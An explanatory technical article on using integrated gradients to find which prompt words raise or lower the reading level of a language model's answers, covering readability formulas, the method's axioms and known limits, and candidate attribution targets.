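# Integrated gradients for finding which prompt words make a language model's response complex

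## What it means to ask which prompt words made an answer hard to read

Integrated gradients is a method for giving each input of a neural network a share of the credit for the network's output. In a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the inputs are the words of the prompt, and the output can be any number computed from the model. If that number is the reading difficulty of the answer, we can use the method to ask which prompt words made the answer harder or easier to read.

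*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 13,392 "why" questions for testing explanations, gives two short answers to "Why is the sky blue?" A high-school student might prefer "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules", while a physics graduate might prefer "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength". The researchers wrote this pair as an illustration, but real chatbots adjust their answers in much the same way. In *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms* (2024), a post on the New Savanna blog, ChatGPT was asked for definitions suited to a five-year-old and described a tulip as "a pretty flower that comes in lots of colors". In a separate session, the blogger asked for definitions as a professional biologist might give them, and ChatGPT described a tulip as "a perennial bulbous plant of the genus Tulipa".

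When two requests differ by only a few words, we don't need a special method to find which words made one answer harder to read. The responsible words are harder to find in most prompts. A long prompt may contain instructions, background, an example and a question, and any of these could lead to longer sentences or rarer words in the answer.

### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a phrase like "five-year-old" is several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often a few thousand) that represents the token inside the model.

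The model uses these lists to calculate, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a stop signal or the answer reaches a length limit.

The settings used to draw each token can affect how hard the answer is to read. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured the reading level of answers to workplace questions using two common settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.8. As an example with invented numbers, a model might follow "The sky is blue because" with "the" at a probability of 0.4, "sunlight" at 0.3, "of" at 0.2 and "Rayleigh" at 0.1. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely,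 and 0.6 lowers the probability of "Rayleigh" to about 0.05. The nucleus rule then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8. This keeps "the", "sunlight" and "of" but removes "Rayleigh", the technical word, so the model cannot choose it at this point.

The same prompt can also, by chance, produce an easy answer on one run and a harder one on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence about what a prompt does. Fuentes and Mueller drew five answers to each question and averaged them.

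### Gradients and attributions

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. If raising one number in an embedding by 0.001 raises the output by 0.002, the gradient for that number is 2. A token can't change by a tiny amount, since there is no token a thousandth of the way from "child" to "adult". Gradient methods therefore work on the numbers in the token's embedding, which can change by any amount. This gives each token as many gradients as its embedding has numbers, and the method has to combine them into one score.

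The intuition in Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes is that a token matters if changing it would change the output a lot. A single gradient measures this only for very small changes. If a prompt mentions a child three times, for example, the answer may already be about as simple as the model can make it. A small change to any one mention would then change almost nothing, so all three gradients would be close to zero, even though the mentions together explain the simple answer. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the real prompt.

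The result, called an attribution, gives each input token a score, which can be negative, for the amount of the output quantity that the method assigns to it. If the quantity is the answer's reading level in school grades, a score of −4 on "child" means the method attributes a drop of four grades to that token, and +1 on "wavelength" means it attributes a rise of one grade.

A score of −4 on "child" describes the model's calculation relative to a chosen baseline, and a different baseline can give a different score. Deleting the word will not necessarily raise the grade by four. In its notes, Bau Lab warns students to check high scores by intervention. For example, if "France" scores high for the output "Paris", they can replace it with "Italy" and see whether the output becomes "Rome". The lab also points out that some tokens matter only in combination. In "this is not for a child", the words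 "not" and "child" act together, and there is no obviously right way to split the credit between them.

### Putting a number on difficulty

Response complexity means how hard an answer is to read, according to a stated formula, classifier or human test. The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

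A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about grade 11.1. With 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, the sum is 3.9 + 15.34 − 15.59, or about grade 3.7. A small change in vocabulary can raise the grade by about one, since that takes only nine extra syllables per hundred words. Adding between two and three words to every sentence has the same effect.

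We can apply the same calculation to the two answers about the sky, though one sentence is a very small sample. The student's version has 7 words and 11 syllables, so its grade is 5.7. The physicist's has 11 words and 21 syllables, so its grade is 11.2.

Three other formulas turn up often in this literature:

- Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two ingredients, as Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, explain, but a higher score means an easier text.
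- Gunning Fog estimates years of schooling from sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables.
- Coleman-Liau replaces syllables with letters, and works from the average numbers of letters and sentences per 100 words, as Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, set out.

The formulas can give the same text different grades. The easy text above scores about 87 on Flesch Reading Ease, which the conversion table in *ELI-Why* places in sixth grade rather than third or fourth. A grade therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

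The Flesch-Kincaid grade looks fairly dependable for averages over many texts but much less so for a single answer. Fuentes and Mueller tested it on OneStopEnglish, a collection of 64 documents that each exist in three versions for learners of English. The average grade rose from 8.4 for the elementary versions to 10.1 for the intermediate and 11.2 for the advanced ones. Within each level, however, the standard deviation was 1.7 to 1.9 grades, at least as large as the step from one level to the next. The formula also doesn't measure whether the ideas themselves are difficult.

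### Why the question matters: a measurement from July 2026

People increasingly ask chatbots medical questions, and the answers are often hard to read. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five free chatbots 12 questions about irritable bowel syndrome and scored the 60 answers. No chatbot met the target of a sixth-grade reading level on any formula the researchers used. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade levels were 10.65 for Copilot, 11.09 for ChatGPT, 11.84 for DeepSeek, 13.06 for Perplexity and 14.43 for Gemini.

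The exact figures are uncertain, partly because each chatbot answered each question only once. The researchers also stripped out bullet and numbering marks before scoring, so list items without full stops may have run together into long sentences, which would raise the grade. This seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, because every chatbot scored at grade 14 or above on Coleman-Liau, which depends mainly on word length.

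The prompts were plain questions, such as "What diet is recommended for irritable bowel syndrome?", that didn't specify an audience or style. If someone wanted easier answers, it would help to know whether anything in that wording raised the reading grade. The medical term may have raised it. It is also possible that no word in the question did, and that the chatbots write at this level by default.

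### Two questions that are easy to confuse

"Which words made this hard to read?" can mean two things.

Asking what made an answer hard to read can mean asking which words in the finished answer are difficult. In the physicist's sentence about the sky, "proportional" has four syllables and "selective" has three, and both raise the grade. A reader can find such words with only the text and a measure of difficulty, without knowing who or what wrote the text or what it was replying to.

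The question can also be about which words in the prompt caused the model to write a hard text, and that is the sense used here. The prompts in *ELI-Why* show that the two questions can have very different answers. For simple explanations, Joshi and colleagues told the model that the user "holds a basic american elementary school education". For advanced ones, they described a user with a PhD in the field. A tool that marks difficult words would pick out "elementary" and "education" in the first prompt, which have five and four syllables, although they are there to make the answer simpler. It would probably pass over "PhD", which is there to make the answer more advanced.

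Let *C*(*y*) be the difficulty of an answer *y*. To find which words of the answer make it hard to read, we divide *C*(*y*) among the words of *y*. To find which words of a prompt *x* are responsible, we take the average of *C*(*y*) over all the answers a model might give to *x* and divide that average among the words of *x*. The prompt affects the difficulty of an answer through the whole model and a long series of random draws.

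Studies of readability classifiers deal with which words make a text hard to read. No published study appears to have used integrated gradients to explain how prompt tokens affect the readability of the whole response. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related problems, and it is easy to mistake a result about the text for one about the prompt, or the reverse.

Some of the difficulty does not come from the user's words. The five chatbots in the bowel syndrome study received identical questions, yet the medians for Copilot and Gemini were almost four grades apart. Training, web search or hidden instructions from the company could explain that gap. Training alone can have a large effect. *LittleLearner* (2026) compares a model whose training material stops at elementary-school level with a matched model without that restriction. Asked "What is gravity?", the restricted model answered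 "Gravity is the force that pulls everything down", while the unrestricted model mentioned the inverse square of the distance between two objects.

Models also have a default reading level. Oh and colleagues sorted answers into six school levels and tested GPT-4o mini on a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They found that when no grade was specified, about 98% of its answers were at middle-school level or above. An attribution over prompt tokens can't assign this default to any token, because it compares two inputs to the same model. At most, it can show which words moved the answer away from the level the baseline produces.

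### Who can run the method

Computing a gradient requires working backwards through every step of the model's calculation, which can't be done without the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A chat window returns only text, and Liang and colleagues note that companies usually keep the weights of commercial models private. An outside researcher who wanted to know why Gemini's answers came out at grade 14 therefore could not run integrated gradients on Gemini, although Google could.

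Outsiders can use integrated gradients only on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fuentes and Mueller used three of these, two from Google's Gemma family and Llama 3 8B from Meta. Inseq, a software library that computes attributions for text generators, supports Llama and several older open models, according to Bau Lab's notes. For a closed chatbot, the practical alternative is to delete or replace words in the prompt, run it again and measure the new response, which takes many runs but no gradients. Researchers can also compute attributions on an open model and test whether they hold for a closed one. They need to do this test each time because five chatbots differed widely on the same 12 questions.

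## How integrated gradients works and what mathematics guarantees about it

A gradient can be zero for an input that had a large effect on the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, give a small example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. So f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the real input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that changed. But f is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and a score based on that gradient would give x no credit.

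Researchers call this saturation, and it may be what happens in the prompt that mentions a child three times. In the numerical example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output changed.

### The formula

When a model has many inputs, the score of input number i is

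IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the target, the single number we want to explain, such as the average reading grade of the model's answers. The list x contains all the numbers in the prompt's embeddings, and x′ is a list of the same length for the baseline. α marks a position on the straight line between them, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the prompt. At 0.5, every number is halfway between its two values. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the target with respect to one number in the list, xᵢ, and the integral averages that gradient over the line. We multiply the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is how much that number changes from the baseline to the prompt.

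Because of this last step, a number that is the same in the baseline and the prompt always scores zero. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a translation system, their baseline set every embedding to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the text. The markers therefore always scored zero, regardless of how the system used them.

For text, the points between the two ends of the line are lists of numbers that usually don't correspond to any word. In the sentence "the movie was good!", an example from *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), the path for "good" runs from the embedding of a padding token to the embedding of "good". The model can still process the points in between, but it wasn't trained on them, which is one reason the choice of baseline and path matters.

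A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, 2, …, m

In the ReLU example with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for the translation system because it was so far from linear.

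With m = 1, the only point left is the real prompt. If the baseline is zero, the score becomes the input multiplied by its gradient, an older method called input times gradient. This takes little compute but fails under saturation, so in the ReLU example it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

The formula scores each number in an embedding separately, so we add these scores to get the token's score. If an embedding had only three numbers, with scores of +2, −5 and −1, the token would score −4. Some people instead use the Euclidean length of the list of scores, which here is about 5.5. A length is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that made the response more complex from words that made it simpler. The token scores also no longer add up to the change in the target.

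### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a way to judge attribution methods without relying on experiments. The obvious experiment is to remove the highest-scoring inputs and see whether the output changes. If the result looks wrong, though, the cause could be a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, or an altered input unlike anything the model has seen. They couldn't find a test that separated these causes. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, many of which economists had already worked out for splitting the cost of a shared project. Integrated gradients satisfies all of the following:

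- Sensitivity has two parts. If the baseline and the input differ in one number and produce different outputs, that number must get a non-zero score. If the output never depends on a number, its score must be zero.
- Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, however their builders constructed them.
- Linearity requires that, if the target is a weighted sum of two other targets, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
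- Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the target at the prompt minus the target at the baseline.

Plain gradients fail the first part of sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail implementation invariance because the chain rule doesn't hold for the quantities they use. As they work backwards through the network, they use differences between the input and a reference instead of gradients.

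Linearity is useful for readability because the Flesch-Kincaid grade is a weighted sum of average words per sentence and average syllables per word. We can attribute each average separately, multiply the scores by 0.39 and 11.8 respectively, and add them. If "wavelength" gets a score of +1 for words per sentence and +0.05 for syllables per word, its score for the grade must be 0.39 + 0.59, or about one grade. We can then see that the word's effect on vocabulary contributed more than its effect on sentence length.

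Implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee for text than it sounds. It requires two models to receive the same attributions only if their outputs match on every possible input, including partially scaled embeddings that no prompt can produce. Two language models could give identical answers to every prompt anyone could type, but behave differently on those embeddings and so receive different attributions without violating the axiom.

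### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness takes only a few lines. Let g(α) be the value of the target at position α on the line:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

So g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and each term of the sum on the right into IGᵢ. The scores therefore add up to the change in the target.

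The argument needs gradients to exist at almost every point on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that this can fail for the function max(x₁, x₂). The function has a crease wherever its two inputs are equal, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along that crease, so integrated gradients is undefined for that line. This is unlikely to be a problem in current language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list the nonlinear operations in Llama 3 as normalisation, a smooth activation function and attention, and all of these have gradients everywhere.

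Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. If the average grade is 11 at the baseline and 5 at the real prompt, the token scores should add up to −6, and if they don't, the calculation needs more steps. Passing this check is little evidence that the right tokens got the credit, because a method that gave the whole change to the first token of every prompt would also be complete.

Some evidence from inside language models suggests that completeness is a weak test of an attribution method. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by how much they contributed to choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They compared integrated gradients with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. RelP also satisfies a form of completeness, because it conserves the total score from layer to layer. In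 almost all settings, it did better than integrated gradients at finding small sets of neurons that reproduced the model's behaviour. Integrated gradients might have done better with more than the ten steps they gave it, and the result for neurons may not hold for prompt words.

### Two words that act together

The best-known rule for dividing a joint effect among several inputs is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It gives each player the average change that player causes when the players are added one at a time in random order (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). For a prompt, the players would be the words, and we could start from the baseline and switch them to their real values one by one.

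Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words, which is 1,048,576 subsets for 20 words. Integrated gradients corresponds to a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities, which Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. This version increases all the inputs together in tiny steps and credits each input for its part of each change in the output, instead of adding whole words one at a time in random orders.

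In the next two examples, x₁ and x₂ each stand for a word, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. The baseline is (0, 0) and the prompt is (1, 1), so both inputs equal α at a fraction α of the way along the path.

Suppose first that the effect needs both words, so that f = x₁x₂. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the path. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so x₁ scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does x₂. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) get the same result in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*.

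Now suppose either word is enough on its own, so f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which equals 1 − α on the path and averages 0.5. Both words score 0.5, as before, although deleting only one of them now leaves f unchanged.

The table adds a case in which each word contributes half of the effect independently.

| How the words combine | Integrated gradients, each word | Input times gradient, each word | Drop after deleting one word | Drop after deleting both |
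|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish these three cases, because both give each word 0.5 in all of them. Input times gradient happens to match the effect of deleting one word here, but its scores add up to the right total only in the independent case.

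Suppose that only "simply" and "child" in the prompt "explain simply to a child" affect the response's reading grade, which averages 11 without them and 5 with both. Each word scores −3, a fair division of the six-grade drop, whether either word is enough to cause the drop or both are needed. This score doesn't predict what deleting a word would do. Deleting "simply" would leave the grade at 5 if "child" is enough on its own, and raise it to 11 if the model needs both words, while the score might suggest a rise to 8.

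This kind of redundancy is probably common in real prompts, because people who want a simple answer often ask for it in several ways. If any one of n words is enough, each scores 1/n of the effect, so every extra request for simplicity makes the others look less important. One response is to score groups of words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that group scores can. In the example, a score of −6 for "simply" and "child" together would correctly predict the effect of deleting both. Finding which words belong in a group requires masking them together as well as separately.

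Integrated gradients doesn't always divide credit equally between inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a zero baseline and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller at every point along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

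According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, if the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divides the value of a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the first input gets 100/101 of the credit and the second gets 1/101. They consider this fair because the first input appears a hundred times in the multiplication.

But suppose that x₁ and x₂ are words, which a prompt either contains or doesn't. Then x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, just like x₁x₂. Running all four possible prompts would show that the two words are equally necessary. Integrated gradients would still score them at 0.99 and 0.01, and the whole difference would come from inputs in which the words are only partly present, which no real prompt can produce.

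### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that their method satisfies the axioms, and also that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. A path method adds up gradients along a route, not necessarily straight, from the baseline to the input. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy the axioms.

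Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false. The original paper had taken it from a theorem about sharing costs by the economist Eric Friedman. In that setting, serving more people never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. Neural networks don't have these restrictions, since adding a word to a prompt can lower the reading grade.

Their counterexample uses f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). The first leg adds nothing to either score, because x₁ is still 0. On the second, x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets +1. On the third, x₂ falls back to 0 while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets −1. These scores satisfy all four axioms and add up to zero, as they should, but the second word gets −1 even though it is absent from both the baseline and the input. This could not happen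 on a monotone path, where no coordinate reverses direction, and Friedman's theorem covered only monotone paths.

To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input get a negative score if the target never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their real values. With this axiom, the only methods left are averages over steady paths. To prove this, they take any smooth function and add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. They then apply Friedman's theorem to the sum and use linearity to subtract the linear function's contribution.

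Lerma and Lucas (2021) also corrected the symmetry claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, finding other paths that preserve symmetry. These paths leave the straight line only when the axiom doesn't apply. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later restored uniqueness by adding the requirement that scores stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They found three other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

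Shapley values have a similar problem. They too have a uniqueness theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that it doesn't specify what it means for an input to be absent. One popular version fills in absent inputs with averages from the training data. In one of their examples, the model's output is y², so x has no effect, but x and y tend to occur together in the data. Filling in averages gives x and y 11.25 each. If absent inputs take baseline values instead, x gets zero.

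The dispute probably changes little for someone studying prompts, because integrated gradients still satisfies every axiom on the list. The claim that no other method satisfies them all was wrong, and the corrected claim depends on extra axioms that are harder to justify for words. For example, the symmetry axiom applies only when swapping two inputs never changes the output, and word order usually matters in language.

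Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, raise a more basic objection, that the axioms themselves are too restrictive. They show that any method with completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under some further conditions, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where M measures how curved the model is, d is the number of inputs, and L measures how strongly the method's scores react to changes in the model. If the model is linear, the remainder is zero, every such method agrees, and the extra steps of integrated gradients add nothing to a single gradient. The bound is much less informative for a real prompt. With 20 tokens and 4,000 numbers per embedding, d is 80,000, so even a little curvature allows a large remainder.

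### What the scores cannot tell us

The most serious challenge came from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that, for any method that is complete and linear, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than chance at predicting how the model would respond to a change in one input.

A prompt with a single word shows why. Let the word's strength go from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the real prompt, and suppose the reading grade is 6 at the baseline and 8 at the prompt. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at +2, however the grade changes in between. If the grade rises steadily, making the word a little stronger would raise it further. If it climbs to 9 halfway along and then falls to 8, a stronger word would lower it. If it reaches 8 halfway and stays there, a small change in the word's strength would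 not affect it.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any rule that uses the attribution to decide between any two ways the model might respond near the real input, such as rising and falling. The rate at which the rule is right when the model rises and the rate at which it is right when the model falls, each taken in the worst case, can't add up to more than 1. Flipping a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0.

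The proof needs two assumptions:

- The baseline must lie outside the small region around the input that we are asking about. This is almost always true, since people choose baselines that are very different from the input.
- The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with simple bends outside it. For any score we like, Bilodeau and colleagues can then construct a model that has the chosen behaviour near the input and produces that score.

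ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. Large language models have a different design, but they seem unlikely to be less flexible in this respect.

A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing an input would increase the output. A score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the input either, because the output may have risen and fallen again along the path. For small enough changes, a plain gradient correctly measures both the direction of the output's change and its sensitivity to the input, so it is more reliable for this narrow task.

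The theorem is a worst-case result over a very large family of models, including strange ones that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation in two ways. First, they prove an average-case result for the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the true slope at least a quarter of the time.

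They also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables (on credit approval and the origin of wines, for example) and three image collections. For 20 examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular approximation to Shapley values, stayed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

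These results make the worst case harder to dismiss, but they don't settle whether it applies to prompts. The networks were small, and none of them processed text. The experiments also made small changes to continuous features, while someone editing a prompt deletes or replaces whole words. Completeness gives the exact effect of changing every word to its baseline value at once, but not the effect of changing only one. We don't need the theorem to see this, because the two-word examples show that words with the same score can have very different effects when deleted.

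The way out that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide exactly what we want to know and then test it directly. They illustrate this with the question of whether a small change in a feature can move the output by more than a given amount ε. The test tries n random changes of size up to δ and answers yes if any of them moves the output by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and if the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, it catches a real effect with probability

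1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a change in the feature of up to 5% and an output threshold of 1%, five tries are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of tries needed rises very quickly when features can act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 tries.

A more recent method tries to be as direct with less computation. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a language model's internal components so that keeping only the top of the ranking preserves a behaviour the researcher has chosen. They argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because their method learns an order instead of scores that must add up, and because it optimises for the researcher's actual question. That wouldn't guarantee that a ranking is right, but the method came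 first on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, which tests rankings by intervening on the model. Its average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

For prompts, the direct question might be whether deleting "child" raises the average grade by at least one. In a 20-word prompt, it is manageable to test deleting each of the 20 words and each of the 190 pairs, but there are more than a million possible combinations. Attributions could help choose which combinations to try first. No theorem guarantees that this finds the best ones, so how well it works has to be measured on real models.

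## Turning the complexity of a response into a number that can be attributed

Integrated gradients needs a target that changes smoothly with the prompt's embeddings, but the reading grade of a finished answer does not change smoothly. Suppose we change one number in the embedding of "child" by 0.001. The probability that the next word is "sunlight" might move from 0.300 to 0.301. If the program reuses the same random numbers, it will almost certainly produce the same answer, with the same grade. The gradient of the grade is therefore zero almost everywhere. At the few points where a different word comes out, the grade jumps and has no gradient.

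We can avoid this problem by building the target from the model's probabilities, which do change smoothly. At least five such targets are possible, and they measure different things. Researchers already attribute two of them, the log-probability of an answer and the contrast between two possible outputs, to the words of a prompt. The other three are built from standard results, and similar quantities appear in work on training language models.

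A small invented model makes the targets easier to compare. It gives a hard answer (grade 14) with probability s(c) and otherwise an easy answer (grade 6), where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Hard answers have two equally difficult wordings, A and B, and the model picks A with probability s(t). The prompt contains an audience word, such as "physicist", which sets c to 2, and a topic word, such as "sky", which sets t to 3. Both c and t are 0 at the baseline, so each choice is 50/50. The audience word raises the chance of a hard answer from 50% to 88%. The topic word affects only which hard wording the model uses, so a target that measures complexity should attribute nothing to the topic word.

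### The log-probability of the answer

The most common target takes one answer y, holds it fixed, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F(x) = log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Attributing the response's log-probability to the prompt is a way to find which prompt words made that exact text likely. A token with a score of 0.69 is credited with doubling the text's probability, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69.

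It is the default in Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, according to *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The user supplies a prompt and, optionally, an answer. The library runs integrated gradients on the embedding layer and returns a score for each prompt token, both for the whole answer and for each token in it. If the user supplies no answer, the model writes one by always taking the most likely next token, up to a default limit of 25 tokens (Captum, *LLM Attribution Classes*). That is about one sentence, too short for a dependable reading grade, so anyone studying readability should supply the full answer.

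The main advantage of scoring a known answer is that it takes little compute. A model can score every token of the answer in one pass, so 50 steps along the path take 50 forward and backward passes. This made it practical for Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) to use Captum's version, with 25 steps, as one of two attribution methods in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, which covers over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

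The trouble is that this target explains the wording of the answer, not its complexity. In the invented model, wording A has probability s(c) × s(t), so

log p(A) = log s(c) + log s(t)

Each term depends on one word, so integrated gradients gives each word the change in its own term. The audience word gets log 0.881 − log 0.5, or 0.566. The topic word gets log 0.953 − log 0.5, or 0.645, which is larger even though the topic word has no effect on difficulty.

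Something similar probably happens with real prompts, since a text about the sky is likely only if the prompt is about the sky. The scores can also be hard to interpret. Captum's tutorial gives a Llama 2 model a prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer who lives in Florida, and stops just before listing his interests. When the tutorial attributes the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" to the prompt's tokens, "lives" gets the highest score.

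A different answer to the same prompt can give quite different scores. Admoni and colleagues compared the scores for a model's answer to a question with the scores for its explanation of that answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.42, and the cosine similarity, which also depends on the size of the scores, averaged only 0.02. An explanation is a different kind of text from an answer, so the scores for two answers to the same prompt would probably agree more closely.

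Drawing many answers and averaging their scores doesn't fix the problem. If we draw the answers at the real prompt, the averaged scores add up to the average of log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It covers every way the prompt changed the answers, including their topic, language and tone. In the invented model, averaging puts the topic word further ahead, at 0.44 against 0.33.

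### A harder version against a plainer one

Subtracting the log-probability of a plainer answer removes some of what the two texts have in common:

F(x) = log p(y_hard | x) − log p(y_plain | x)

Attributing the difference in log-probability between a hard answer and a plain one shows which prompt words made the model favour the harder text. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, illustrate this kind of contrast with the prompt "Amanda was respected by some". The word "some" accounts for the model choosing "waitresses" over "waitress", and "respected" for it choosing a word for people over "pictures". They credit Yin and Neubig (2022) with the first contrastive gradients for language models. These contrasts compare single tokens, but the formula extends to whole answers because the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens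 can be summed. Because integrated gradients are linear, each prompt word's score is its score for the hard answer minus its score for the plain one, which roughly doubles the computation.

If we compare wording A with the easy answer in the invented model, the target becomes

log [s(c) s(t)] − log [1 − s(c)] = c + log s(t)

The audience word now scores 2 and the topic word still scores 0.645. The order is right, but the topic word should score zero. It would if it affected the wording of the easy answer in the same way, because the two terms would then cancel. The two versions should therefore differ only in difficulty.

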